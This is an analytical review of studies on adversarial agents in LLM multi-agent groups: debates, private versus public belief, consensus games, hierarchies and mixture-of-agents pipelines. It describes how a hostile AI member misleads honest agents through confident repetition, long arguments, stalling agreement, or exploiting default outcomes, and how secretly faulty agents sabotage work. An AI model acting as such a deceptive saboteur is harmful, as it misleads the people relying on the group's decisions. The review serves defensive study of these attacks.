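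An adversarial member never concedes, so the correct members can win only by keeping each other convinced. A member that is sincerely wrong can be nearly as stubborn if it has a reason to trust its information. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave one of three honest members a false fact, which cut the accuracy of groups running on GLM-4.7-Flash by 15.8 points on a set of ethics questions.

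### Do stronger models resist better, or persuade better?

Stronger models usually resist the adversary better. GPT-4o yielded far less than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 far less than Llama. In the Hamburg pipe problem, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini never accepted the false answer, although with 30 runs the true acceptance rate for either could be as high as 12%. Zhang and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, resisted most and GPT-3.5 least, which suggests to them that resistance may not depend directly on size.

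GPT-4o solved the pipe problem correctly in only 62% of runs. In the other 38%, it rejected the adversarial adviser's number but did not reach the correct one. Some of those errors might have occurred without any adviser, and the adviser might have caused others by confusing the leader.

Stronger models also seem to persuade better, at least when the listener stays the same. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o moved the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B further than smaller ones did. Figures from Nilayam and colleagues are consistent with this. After one exchange, Llama copies were right 40.6% of the time with a hostile Llama in the group and 34.2% with a hostile gpt-oss-120b. The two percentages don't cover exactly the same answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

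A member can be persuasive without being especially capable. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one model defended a falsehood against a truthful opponent, and another copy of the same model judged the debate. Models with as few as 3 billion parameters could win while defending the falsehood. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three honest models debated which disease a plant had. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet on 324 occasions another member cited its reasoning when changing a verdict.

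The harm an adversary does seems to depend partly on the gap in ability between it and the honest members. The adversarial gpt-oss-120b cut the accuracy of the weaker Llama copies to 22% but hardly affected GPT-4.1. A group can also do badly without any gap. In the experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues, the accuracy of honest copies of the small model Llama 3 8B fell from 43.1% to 15.9% on the medical questions when the adversary was another copy of the same model. If a newer model replaces every member at once, the gap may stay about the same. A group that admits outside agents cannot control the gap, because the attacker can choose a stronger model.

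Making members more stubborn would not be a simple remedy. When Hao and colleagues made members less likely to adopt others' answers, whether right or wrong, the members made fewer harmful switches but also fewer corrections, and accuracy did not detectably improve. In the Llama groups, members' readiness to change their answers let the adversary cut accuracy to 22%, but it had also let an honest member raise accuracy to 71%.

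## What members believe in private, in AI groups and human groups

Members of a debate usually answer where the others can see them, so a switch to the adversarial member's answer doesn't show whether a member has come to believe it or has only stopped resisting. Social psychologists call the first private acceptance and the second public compliance. A member that only complied would still vote for the right answer in a secret ballot, while one that accepted the falsehood would carry it into its next task, even if the group had settled on the truth.

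### Majorities and minorities in human groups

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch put one real participant in a group of planted ones and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of 18 trials, the planted members all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them on a little over a third of those trials, though people judging the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the participants never gave in. When Asch let participants write their answers privately, they agreed with the majority much less often, so a good deal of the public agreement had been compliance.

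A lone adversarial member, by contrast, faces a majority that disagrees with it. Asch tested this too, by placing one planted member who gave wrong answers among sixteen real participants, and they laughed at the planted member. But they could all see which lines matched, and a false claim is harder to dismiss when nobody can check it.

A small minority can have some influence if it never wavers. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969), in *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority*, put two planted members in groups of six and showed them 36 blue slides. When the two called every slide green, the four real participants called 8.42% of them green. When the two called 24 slides green and 12 blue, the figure was 1.25%, and in groups without planted members it was close to zero.

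The participants then took a colour test that they believed was part of an unrelated study. Sitting behind cardboard screens, they wrote down whether each of 16 disks, ten of them ambiguous, was blue or green. Those who had heard the consistent minority called more disks green than other participants did. Moscovici and colleagues concluded that the minority had changed how people divided blue from green, not just what they said aloud. The shift also appeared in people who had never called a slide green in front of the group.

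Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) repeated the idea with a single planted member, who always called the slides green. They also asked participants what colour afterimage they saw on a white screen after each slide. The afterimage is hard to fake because it differs for blue and green, and few people know which colour goes with which. Some participants had been shown invented results in which 18.2% of people saw green, and others results in which 81.8% did. The afterimages shifted towards the one for green only among participants who had been told green was the minority view, and they shifted more after the planted member had left. Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing this result, so it is weak evidence that one persistent person can change what others see.

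### Private answers in groups of ten agents

Huang and colleagues ran the closest equivalent with AI agents. In their groups of ten copies of one model, zero, one or three members defended the same false answer, and every honest member answered privately after each of the sixteen rounds. The researchers used 143 questions from three collections and repeated the experiment with six models. In one question, the adversarial members say that Muriel Spark wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, which is by John Wyndham.

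In groups without an adversarial member, 0.6% of the honest members privately gave the false answer at the end. The share was 44.8% with one adversarial member and 60.5% with three. The adversarial members used only confident assertion, since their instructions told them not to invent sources.

Honest members gave the false answer in private much more often than they endorsed it in the chat. With three adversarial members, they privately gave it after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in only 19.7%. Asch found the reverse, and Huang and colleagues note that most earlier studies of AI groups had also found public compliance. Members that privately gave the true answer endorsed the false one in just 2.3% of their turns.

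| Public message of a member whose private answer is false | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Endorses the false answer | 34.3% |
| Ignores it or changes the subject | 36.6% |
| Hedges | 21.2% |
| Rejects it | 7.4% |

In the discussion of where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, for instance, one honest member privately settled on the false answer, Orchies, before the second round. In the chat, it only remarked on how many members had come across Amsterdam and asked why the others were so sure of Orchies.

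The pattern resembles Moscovici's, in which a consistent minority changed private judgments more than public ones. But there may be a simpler explanation, which is that members have more reason to speak when they disagree with a claim than when they have come to accept it. Huang and colleagues argue that the free form of the chat can't explain the gap, because members holding the true answer rejected the claim in 61.9% of their turns, far more often than members holding the false answer endorsed it. But we would expect that difference if members speak up mainly to object. Members who were silent about the claim may therefore have agreed with it without trying to hide their agreement.

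How a group makes its decision could change the outcome. With three adversarial members and seven honest ones, a secret ballot at the end would give the false answer about 7.2 of the ten votes on average. But only about 4.4 of the ten messages in an average round endorse it, so a chair who judged by the transcript would see less than half the group supporting it. With one adversarial member, the secret ballot would be evenly split on average. These are calculations from the reported rates. Huang and colleagues' groups made no final decision, so the experiment doesn't show how often a group would have reported the falsehood.

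### How the false answer spread

Most members that gave in did so early. With three adversarial members, five of the six models reached half their final rate of giving in within one round, and about 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by the fourth. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, where 23% of honest copies held the false answer after the first round, the lowest rate of any model, but 76% did by the end, the highest.

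Honest members that had adopted the false answer seem to have helped persuade others. A member had a 9% chance of adopting it in the next round if no other honest member held it, and a 66% chance if five or more did. Some of this increase probably reflects differences between questions, because a more believable falsehood would win over more members early and also be more likely to persuade the next one. An experimenter could separate the influence of other members from the believability of the falsehood by adding a few endorsements at random.

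Members that still held the true answer did little to stop the false claim from spreading. In more than a third of their turns, they ignored it, hedged or went along with it. Their instructions were to talk naturally, compare what others had said and ask questions, and a member could do all of that while treating Orchies as an interesting possibility. Nobody had asked them to correct errors, and Huang and colleagues didn't test whether such an instruction would have protected the group.

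Members that objected to the false claim were much less likely to change their minds. Among members that held the true answer before a round, 2.3% of those that corrected the claim held the false answer afterward, compared with 39.7% of those that endorsed it. Part of this gap could arise because earlier speakers had already persuaded some members before they endorsed the claim. Huang and colleagues therefore looked separately at members that spoke first in their round, and the gap remained, at 1.8% compared with 27.8%. This doesn't prove that objecting protects a member, since a member that is surer of its answer is more likely both to object and to keep that answer.

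### Does honest company protect a member?

In Huang and colleagues' groups of ten, 39.3% of members were misled, not significantly below the 45.6% among members alone with the adversary, even though the adversary wrote half of all messages in a pair and only a tenth in a group. If the other honest members dilute the adversary's influence, as they may have done in the ranking teams, a member should be safer in a large group than alone with the adversary. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between models.

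| Model | Misled in the group of ten | Misled alone with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| HY3 | 13.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 14.1% | 23.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 43.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 48.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.7% | 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.9% | 83.3% |

The group's average advantage comes entirely from gpt-oss-120b. Across the other five models, the average difference between the columns is almost zero. With 30 questions per model, most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but gpt-oss-120b's is too large for that, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 57 points.

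An honest peer can defend the right answer or pass on the false one, and which it does more seems to differ between models. Copies of gpt-oss-120b gave in slowly when other honest members were present, so some were left to defend the right answer for a while. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may have done more to persuade one another of the false answer. In pairs, the lone honest member had no honest peer to learn the false answer from and still gave in nearly half the time, so the adversary can spread it without help from converts.

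Dilution may also have been weak because the adversary repeated itself equally often in both settings. An honest member could see the adversary's last five messages in each, alongside five other messages in the pair and 45 in the group. If members respond to how often they have seen a claim rather than to its share of the conversation, extra honest messages on other points won't help them much.

### What a private answer measures

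The private question referred to the discussion, so members that gave a false answer may have been summarizing what the group had said. But when Huang and colleagues asked members what they themselves believed, the members kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the truth in 9.1% of cases. Members could also tell their own view from the group's, since 13.7% of those that thought the group had settled on the false answer still gave the true one as their own. Gemma 4 held the falsehood less firmly than gpt-oss-120b. The new wording lowered the rate of false answers from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma 4, but only from 74.0% to 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b.

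However, all of these questions came with a record of the last five rounds. Before the discussion, when members had no record to read, 0.2% gave the false answer, and fresh copies without the record would presumably give it just as rarely. Moscovici's participants could not start afresh, so they took their altered sense of colour into the next test. An agent's private acceptance lasts as long as the conversation stays in its context, so it is a real danger in a long project but easy to undo by starting a new conversation.

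Obscure questions partly explain such high rates, but one adversarial member also misled 33.0% of the members that had given the right answer beforehand. Standing by a correct answer seems to be a different ability from knowing it. On one of the three collections, HY3 and gpt-oss-120b both knew 85% of the answers before any discussion, but with three adversarial members, HY3 gave up 25% of those answers and gpt-oss-120b gave up 80%.

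Constant repetition is a less convincing explanation because much of the damage happened within four rounds. But a single adversarial member worked more slowly than three, so a shorter discussion might have limited its effect. The lack of a warning probably mattered too, since warnings generally raised accuracy in the debates Amayuelas and colleagues ran.

The figures also depend on how DeepSeek-v4-flash labelled the answers and messages. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabelled 200 private answers, the two models agreed on 87.5% of them, and correcting for the disagreements would lower the 60.5% to 57.8%. Public messages are harder to label, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling may have missed implicit endorsements. The true gap between private and public agreement could therefore be somewhat smaller than the measured one (51.6% in private and 19.7% in public).

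### When withheld dissent keeps a group wrong

Withholding dissent matters most when the majority is already wrong, because only the members that disagree can correct it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) modeled this mathematically in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. Each member has a private belief and makes a public statement, and either can be right or wrong. The outcome depends on the share of members that start out right and on the withholding rate c, which is how often a member that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.

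Three more numbers describe how beliefs change. A member that withholds its view adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. A member that states its view reconsiders with a probability of ρ times the share of statements that disagree with it. If it reconsiders, it ends up right with probability r.

Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong, and that a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8. If a correct member withholds its view, it still believes it afterwards half the time, and nobody else learns anything. If it speaks, it reconsiders, because everyone disagrees with it, and stays right with probability 0.8. Its statement also prompts some of the others to reconsider and corrects 0.8 of them on average. A correct member that speaks therefore leads to 1.6 correct members, and one that withholds leads to 0.5. The correct minority grows if

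1.6 × (1 − c) + 0.5 × c > 1,

which is true when c is below 0.545. In general, the threshold is

c* = γ / (γ + a), where γ = ρ(2r − 1).

Below the threshold, even a small correct minority can win the group over. Above it, the group ends up right only if enough members were right at the start. If members that reconsider usually get it wrong, γ is negative, and speaking up doesn't help a correct minority at any withholding rate.

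Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine AI models, using tasks in which each member held different clues and the group could find the answer only by combining them. The further members' withholding rate was above the threshold, the less they improved through discussion. Telling members to value cohesion raised the withholding rate, and telling them to answer honestly lowered it. When the researchers made members always state the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. Making them always state their own view helped only GPT-4o-mini, the only one of the four models in this test whose public and private answers had differed much.

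Models that reason at length before answering withheld their views less often but were quicker to adopt the majority's answer. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold the rest. Turning the reasoning off made discussion more useful.

The model underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start. Groups recovered when the decisive clues came out, which the model can't represent because it leaves out the content of what members say. The relationship was also unclear on one of the four sets of tasks, MuSiQue, where γ was always negative.

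Mansuri and colleagues' model has no adversarial member, but adding one helps to explain what happened in the chatroom. Suppose nine honest members all start out right, and one adversary always states the false answer and never reconsiders. With the values above, c set to 0.4 and chance fluctuations ignored, the group settles with about 4% of honest members privately wrong at any time, because those the adversary misleads soon reconsider and recover. If r is 0.2 instead of 0.8, about 54% are privately wrong, but only about 32% state the false answer, since the others who are wrong see a majority for the truth and withhold their new belief.

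These values are invented, so the resemblance to Huang and colleagues' results proves nothing by itself. But the example shows how a false belief can become common in private while the truth still dominates the conversation. The most important factor is whether members that reconsider tend to find the right answer, which is less likely with obscure facts than with questions they can work out.

### What happens when a group has to agree

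A group puts more pressure on dissenters when it has to reach consensus. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured this in panels of judges. Two AI debaters argued over a question about science or technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One defended a true statement and the other a false one. The judges read the debate, chose a statement and then discussed it among themselves.

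In the main AI panels, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 served as judges and discussed the question for three rounds. The researchers had given each judge either a correct or a mistaken general belief about the topic, so that two started with one view and one with the other. Judges in the minority after the debate switched far more often than those in the majority, especially when the panel had to agree.

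| | Minority judges that switched | Majority judges that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Panel free to disagree | 25.1% | 8.2% |
| Panel had to agree | 53.8% | 5.1% |

Pressure to agree did not sway mistaken minority judges more than correct ones. When the panel was free to disagree, minority judges with the correct belief gave way in 29.3% of cases and those with the mistaken belief in 21.1%, even though the correct ones had reported more confidence. The gap between the two rates could be due to chance. In panels of seven judges that ran on several different models, mistaken minority judges gave way more often than correct ones. The judges in those panels also had different personas, so the mixture of models may not have caused the improvement.

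Requiring agreement also lowered accuracy in the 188 panels where two of the three judges had the correct belief, which is where it should have been safest. A simple majority after the debate would have been right in 92.6% of these panels, but the answer after the discussion was right in only 81.9%, a loss of 20 panels. Carro and colleagues counted a failure to agree as a wrong answer, and about 16 panels in the whole experiment failed to agree. Even if all of those were among the 20, at least four panels with a correct majority must have agreed on the false statement.

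The human judges talked in small groups for three to ten minutes and did not have to agree. About 10% of them changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 13% of the AI judges in three-member panels that were free to disagree. The human judges' changes almost cancelled out, with accuracy going from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100. These figures don't suggest that people are much harder to move than AI judges. Only AI panels were ever required to agree, so the experiment can't show whether people would have responded to that requirement in the same way.

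None of these judges was adversarial. The mistaken ones were instructed to hold their assigned view unless they heard strong reasons to revise it, so some of the switching may reflect how a model balances two instructions. Nobody privately asked the judges that gave way in order to agree what they believed afterwards, so it is also unclear whether they had changed their minds. An adversarial member would not give way. If consensus required its agreement, the honest members could reach one only by accepting the false answer.

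## Agreeing on a number when one member tries to prevent it

Some adversarial members only try to stop a group from deciding. Researchers study them with tasks in which no answer is better than another, such as agreeing on a number, so the group's score measures only whether it can decide.

Even when every member is honest, a group can agree on a wrong answer or get the right one without agreeing. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) had GPT-5.6 and Claude agents work out how many workers a business needed in each of three roles, using facts scattered among the members. The group's answer was the median of their final estimates. In the harder of two tasks, when members explained their estimates to one another, 30.0% of groups got the right answer while their members still disagreed. When members exchanged only numbers, 15.4% of groups agreed on a wrong answer.

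### Honest groups often fail to agree

Berdoz and colleagues gave each honest member a random starting number from 0 to 50 and let the group talk for up to 50 rounds. In every round, each member proposed a number, briefly explained it to everyone and voted on whether to stop. The game ended once two thirds of all members voted to stop. The result was valid only if every honest member held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

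Suppose four honest members start at 12, 20, 31 and 45. They can validly agree on 20 but not on 27, their average, because the agreed number must be one of the starting numbers. This rules out the compromise that agents tend to choose without such a rule.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs without an adversarial member ended in valid agreement. The members were copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models from Alibaba. Groups of the larger model reached valid agreement in 67.4% of runs, and groups of the smaller in 15.8%. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

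This task would be easy if the members shared a rule. Everyone sees the same messages, so they could all adopt the middle number from the first round (or the lower of the two middle numbers in a group of even size) and vote to stop in the next. Without a rule, each member has to guess which number the others will move to, and they can repeatedly guess wrong. The 3f + 1 bound, under which a group of four can tolerate one hostile member, assumes that the honest members follow a suitable procedure, which these agents did not have.

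### Nine members and six votes

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversarial members to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B and ran each setting 25 times. They write that even one adversarial member "collapses consensus success", but they show the rates only in a bar chart. The failures were mostly timeouts, and invalid results were rare.

The adversarial member could not have caused these timeouts with its own vote. The table shows how many votes a group needs to stop, and how many of the eight honest members can withhold their votes while still letting the group stop, assuming the adversarial members never vote to stop.

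| Adversarial members | Group size | Votes needed to stop | Honest members that can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

A group of eight honest members needs six votes to stop, and adding one adversary doesn't change that number. The group of nine times out only if at least three honest members are unwilling to stop in each round. With three or four adversaries, one hesitant honest member is enough to make the group use all 50 rounds.

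The honest members may have hesitated because their numbers never matched, or they may have agreed without realising that they could stop. Their instructions made it easy to miss that they could stop. In the version that warned of possible adversaries, one rule required all agents to propose the same number, while another required this only of the honest ones. A member that followed the first rule would keep talking even after all eight honest members had settled on 20, because the adversary was still at 43. The voting instructions did add that hostile members might never agree and that this was acceptable. Still, some of the timeouts may reflect how Qwen3-14B handled conflicting instructions.

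In a related experiment, the agents didn't vote on when to stop, so a run could fail only if their final numbers differed. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked fifteen honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, to agree on a number from 0 to 50 within a fixed number of rounds. The members saw only one another's latest numbers, without explanations. In sets of ten runs, all fifteen finished on the same number 60–90% of the time without an adversary and 0–80% with two. More rounds didn't reliably help. With two adversaries, the groups agreed in four of ten runs after 10 rounds, seven after 20 and two after 30.

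Part of the difficulty seems to come from having so many numbers to choose from. When Anand and Pappas removed the six highest and six lowest numbers before members saw them, groups without an adversary agreed in all ten runs, compared with six of ten without the filter. Ten runs are too few to be sure that the filter helped these groups, but it had a much larger effect on groups with an adversary, which then agreed almost every time. Those adversaries pushed towards the two ends of the scale, where this kind of filter is most effective. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade it by staying within the range of the honest members' numbers.

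The small number of invalid results in the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Their adversaries had instructions to prevent the honest members from agreeing, and had no number to promote. An adversary that wanted the group to choose 43 might have argued for it from the first round, and a group with no reason to prefer any number might well have accepted it. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one hostile strategy.

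### What a warning costs

Warning agents about possible sabotage may make it harder for them to agree, even when nobody is sabotaging them. All-honest groups of Qwen3-14B agents reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when their instructions didn't mention adversaries, and in 59.1% when the instructions said adversaries might be present. The groups without the warning also converged about twice as fast. If the runs were divided evenly between the two versions, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point difference is roughly 6 to 27 points.

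The version without the warning told members that everyone in the group was honest and that they should trust one another. The 16-point drop, which Berdoz and colleagues attribute to the mere mention of adversaries, is therefore the difference between warning members and reassuring them. A third version that left the subject out would show how much of that difference comes from suspicion and how much from encouraging trust.

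The warning also makes the effect of an attack harder to measure. Berdoz and colleagues illustrate the effect of adversaries with sample runs in which groups without adversaries were reassured, while groups with adversaries were warned. If the groups with adversaries stall more often, either the adversaries or the warning could be responsible. A warned group under attack should be compared with a warned group of honest members, which already fails about 41% of the time. A complete test would also include groups that face an adversary without a warning.

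In question-and-answer debates, warnings generally made groups more accurate, so a developer may still want one. But a warning can hinder agreement in every run, and it helps only when an adversary is present. If that happens in one run out of a hundred, the warning can prevent at most one wrong answer per hundred runs, while a loss like the one with Qwen3-14B would cause about 16 additional failures to agree. The warning would then be worthwhile only if a wrong answer were at least 16 times as bad as a failure to agree.

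### Three honest agents and a fourth member

Sun and colleagues found much less damage in their game with positions from 0 to 20 and a limit of ten rounds. Three honest copies of GPT-4o and a fourth member started at random positions. The researchers instructed each honest member to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral, and tested all ten possible mixtures 50 times each.

The fourth member was a neutral honest agent, an agent instructed to prevent agreement, or an adversary the researchers had trained to do so. The table gives the average for all ten mixtures and the results for four.

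| Honest members | Agreement with a neutral fourth member | With an instructed adversary | With a trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggestible | 96% | 72% | 82% |
| Three neutral | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Two stubborn, one suggestible | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| Two stubborn, one neutral | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| Average of all ten mixtures | 95% | 86% | 83% |

The average loss from either adversary is too large to be chance. The loss is 9 points for the instructed adversary, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 13. The 3-point difference between the two adversaries is much less certain, with an interval of about −2 to 7. Sun and colleagues conclude from these preliminary results that training made the attack more effective, but 500 runs of each kind aren't enough to establish that.

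Groups with two stubborn members and one neutral member agreed more often under attack. With 50 runs per mixture, the margin of error for comparing two entries in the same row is 12 to 15 points, so the rise from 82% to 92% could be chance, and the rise to 96% is only just outside the margin. The scoring may also have contributed. Sun and colleagues define success as all honest members being at the same position. If they applied this definition literally, three members had to agree when the fourth was adversarial, but all four had to agree when it was neutral. Replacing the neutral fourth member with an adversary would then make success easier, and the table would understate the damage in every mixture.

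The attacks also seem to have blocked some groups without slowing the rest. Runs lasted 4.3 rounds on average with a neutral fourth member, 4.6 with the instructed adversary and 4.9 with the trained one, but these averages include failed runs. Assuming each failed run was counted as ten rounds, the successful runs averaged 4.0, 3.7 and 3.9 rounds. The adversaries may have stopped mainly the groups that would have been slow without them. A longer time limit would show whether the blocked groups could not agree or only needed a few more rounds.

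Several things could explain why these groups agreed so much more often than those of Berdoz and colleagues. GPT-4o may be better at the task than the small Qwen models, and three or four members are easier to coordinate than eight. The rules were also looser, since any shared position counted as agreement, including an average. The researchers checked for agreement themselves, so members didn't have to recognise it and vote to stop. An experiment that changed only the stopping rule could show how many of the timeouts happened after members had already agreed.

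### When no decision is the safer outcome

Gao's staffing groups had no adversary, but we can use them to estimate what a requirement to agree would gain and lose. In the harder task, with explanations, 240 groups produced a median answer, and 164 of them were right. In 100 groups, the members' final estimates were close enough to count as agreement, and 92 of those groups were right.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No decision |
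|---|---|---|---|
| Always act on the median | 164 | 76 | 0 |
| Act only if members agree | 92 | 8 | 140 |

Requiring agreement would have prevented 68 wrong answers at the price of 140 undecided cases. If w is the cost of a wrong answer and s the cost of failing to decide, the requirement pays off when

68w > 140s, or s < 0.49w.

For these groups, waiting for agreement makes sense if indecision is less than about half as bad as an error. This calculation assumes that requiring agreement would not have changed how members behaved, but Gao never asked them to agree.

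If the rule required an adversarial member's consent, that member could block all 100 decisions by holding a different estimate. A rule that counted only the honest members would require them to know first who was honest. Requiring two thirds of the members to agree avoids both problems, as long as the honest ones can find one another.

A saboteur that can only stall a group does far less harm than one that can persuade it to make a wrong decision, as long as nothing irreversible happens while the group is undecided. Suppose a group of agents has to approve changes to a supplier's bank details before a company sends a payment. If the group can't agree, the payment is late and an employee phones the supplier. If it agrees on the wrong account, the company may lose the money.

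The situation is reversed if the group has to act to prevent damage. Suppose the agents monitor a network and must agree before they disconnect a server. If an intruder is copying files from it, every additional round of discussion lets more files out. A saboteur working for the intruder can succeed without convincing the group that the server is safe, because the server stays connected while they argue. Disconnecting a healthy server by mistake would only interrupt service for an hour, so this group should act on a majority vote, or even on a single credible alarm.

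In ordinary work, agents appear to settle too early more often than they fail to settle. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 2,677 recorded runs in which the group's decision process was flawed. Members converged without proper checking in 1,913 runs and kept switching or splitting between answers in 834, with some runs in both categories. The counts don't measure how serious each failure was, but they suggest that developers shouldn't try to eliminate every stalled discussion by pushing members to agree faster.

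More discussion does not always help, either. In the harder staffing task, 193 of the groups that shared explanations had the right answer at some point during their ten rounds, and 37 of them later lost it at least once, though some recovered it. A time limit with a safe default protects against both endless argument and abandoning a right answer. The default needs as much care as the discussion, because a saboteur that knows what happens after a deadlock can cause one on purpose. For example, if undecided payments go through automatically at the end of the day, a saboteur that wants a payment made can stall the group instead of persuading it.

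## Group structure, decision rules and added checks

In a debate among equals, every member hears the adversarial member and none can overrule it. Developers often have members pass work down a line, advise a chair or submit answers to separate judges instead. In these groups, the adversary's position determines which members the adversary can mislead and which can correct it.

### Chains, equal groups and hierarchies

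Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared three structures by making one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. (A different Huang and colleagues built the chatroom.) In a linear system, each agent hands its work to the next, for example from analyst to coder to tester. In a flat system, all agents exchange messages as equals. A hierarchical system places another agent above the ones that discuss, such as a judge who hears two debaters.

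The systems wrote computer programs, solved arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot replies was better. One faulty agent lowered performance by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2%, but the three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both ways of introducing errors.

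Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same work, whereas a tester at the end of a chain sees only one. If they are right, the protection comes from having a second version to compare, and a chain with two independent coders might be nearly as safe. The averages may also overstate the hierarchy's advantage, because one linear system and one flat system only wrote programs, by far the most fragile of the four tasks, while both hierarchical systems attempted all four.

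The faulty agent in these comparisons was always one that did the work, such as the coder or a debater. In an additional programming test, the researchers instead made the agent that gives the instructions faulty. Camel, a flat system of two agents, then solved 25.3% of the problems, compared with 29.3% when the other agent was faulty. MetaGPT, a chain of five agents, solved 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. Each gap is only seven or eight problems out of 164, so this is weak evidence that a hostile manager does more harm than a hostile worker.

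Huang, Zhou and colleagues introduced errors either by rewriting an agent's role so that it would secretly make mistakes, or by altering an honest agent's messages to the others. With GPT-3.5, both methods lowered scores by about the same amount (11.4 and 12.1 points). With GPT-4o, the secretly hostile agent lowered scores by 18.2 points, compared with 11.3 for altered messages. GPT-3.5 saboteurs tended to lose track of their assigned role and fix their own errors when the other agents objected.

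Altered messages sometimes improved a system's results. When an obvious planted error led another agent to ask for a correction, the message's honest author also fixed an earlier mistake of its own. An adversarial member would be unlikely to help in this way.

### One hostile adviser and an honest chair

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a structure in which five advisers each give an answer and a reason to a representative, which then decides alone. The advisers never see one another's answers, so a hostile adviser can mislead only the representative, which was always honest in the study.

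Many of their questions are about short stories that invite a stereotyped answer. Some stories include the right answer, while others lack the evidence needed to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". The table shows how often the representative was right when it and its advisers all ran on the same model.

| Model and questions | No hostile adviser | One | Two | Three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
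| GPT-4o, answer stated | 93.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 65.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o, answer unknown | 97.4% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 82.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o, science and mathematics | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, answer stated | 83.4% | 81.4% | 65.1% | 40.2% | 19.7% |

One hostile adviser out of five did little harm. On the story questions, it lowered accuracy by at most 5.1 points, for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. On most of these questions, accuracy fell steeply only once hostile advisers were in the majority, so the representative behaved much like a vote counter. Its instructions encouraged this by telling it to base its answer on the advisers' responses and not to explain its choice. A reasoning model, o4-mini, showed the same pattern. On stories about race with no stated answer, it scored 98.8% with one hostile adviser and 66.8% with three.

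A single hostile adviser could do more harm by writing more. Ko and colleagues varied the length of its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On stories that stated the answer, the longer argument lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9% when the subject was gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% when it was race. A one-sentence argument averaged 50 to 60 words and a three-paragraph one about 250. If the four honest advisers wrote 50 words each, a hostile adviser who wrote three paragraphs produced more than half of what the representative read.

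The effect was much smaller on the same model's exam questions, where three paragraphs lowered the score by less than 2 points more than one sentence did. On stories with no stated answer, three paragraphs made almost no difference. A longer text also has room for more arguments, so the experiment doesn't show that length alone misled the representative. In one example, the hostile adviser argued at length that the story didn't contain enough information, and the representative repeated its wording. That argument may work particularly well on a model that is already good at recognising when an answer is unknown.

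The developer can reduce this effect by giving every adviser the same word limit, but this puts an honest adviser at a disadvantage when its correct answer needs a long explanation.

### A liar among models whose answers are combined

One hostile member did far more damage when the deciding member couldn't check the information it received. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a layered arrangement called a mixture of agents. Three models respond to a question, three more read those responses and write their own, and a final model combines the second set into an answer.

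In the hardest test, the questions were about a long passage. Each helper had a different part of it, and the final model, Mixtral, had none. Mixtral was right 37.9% of the time without helpers and 92.8% with six honest ones. When one helper in the second layer argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, accuracy fell to 44.3%.

Wolf and colleagues then removed the lying agent and its part of the passage. Accuracy rose by 45.1 points, to about 89%. So the lie accounts for about 45 of the 48.5 points that the group lost, and the missing information for only about 3.

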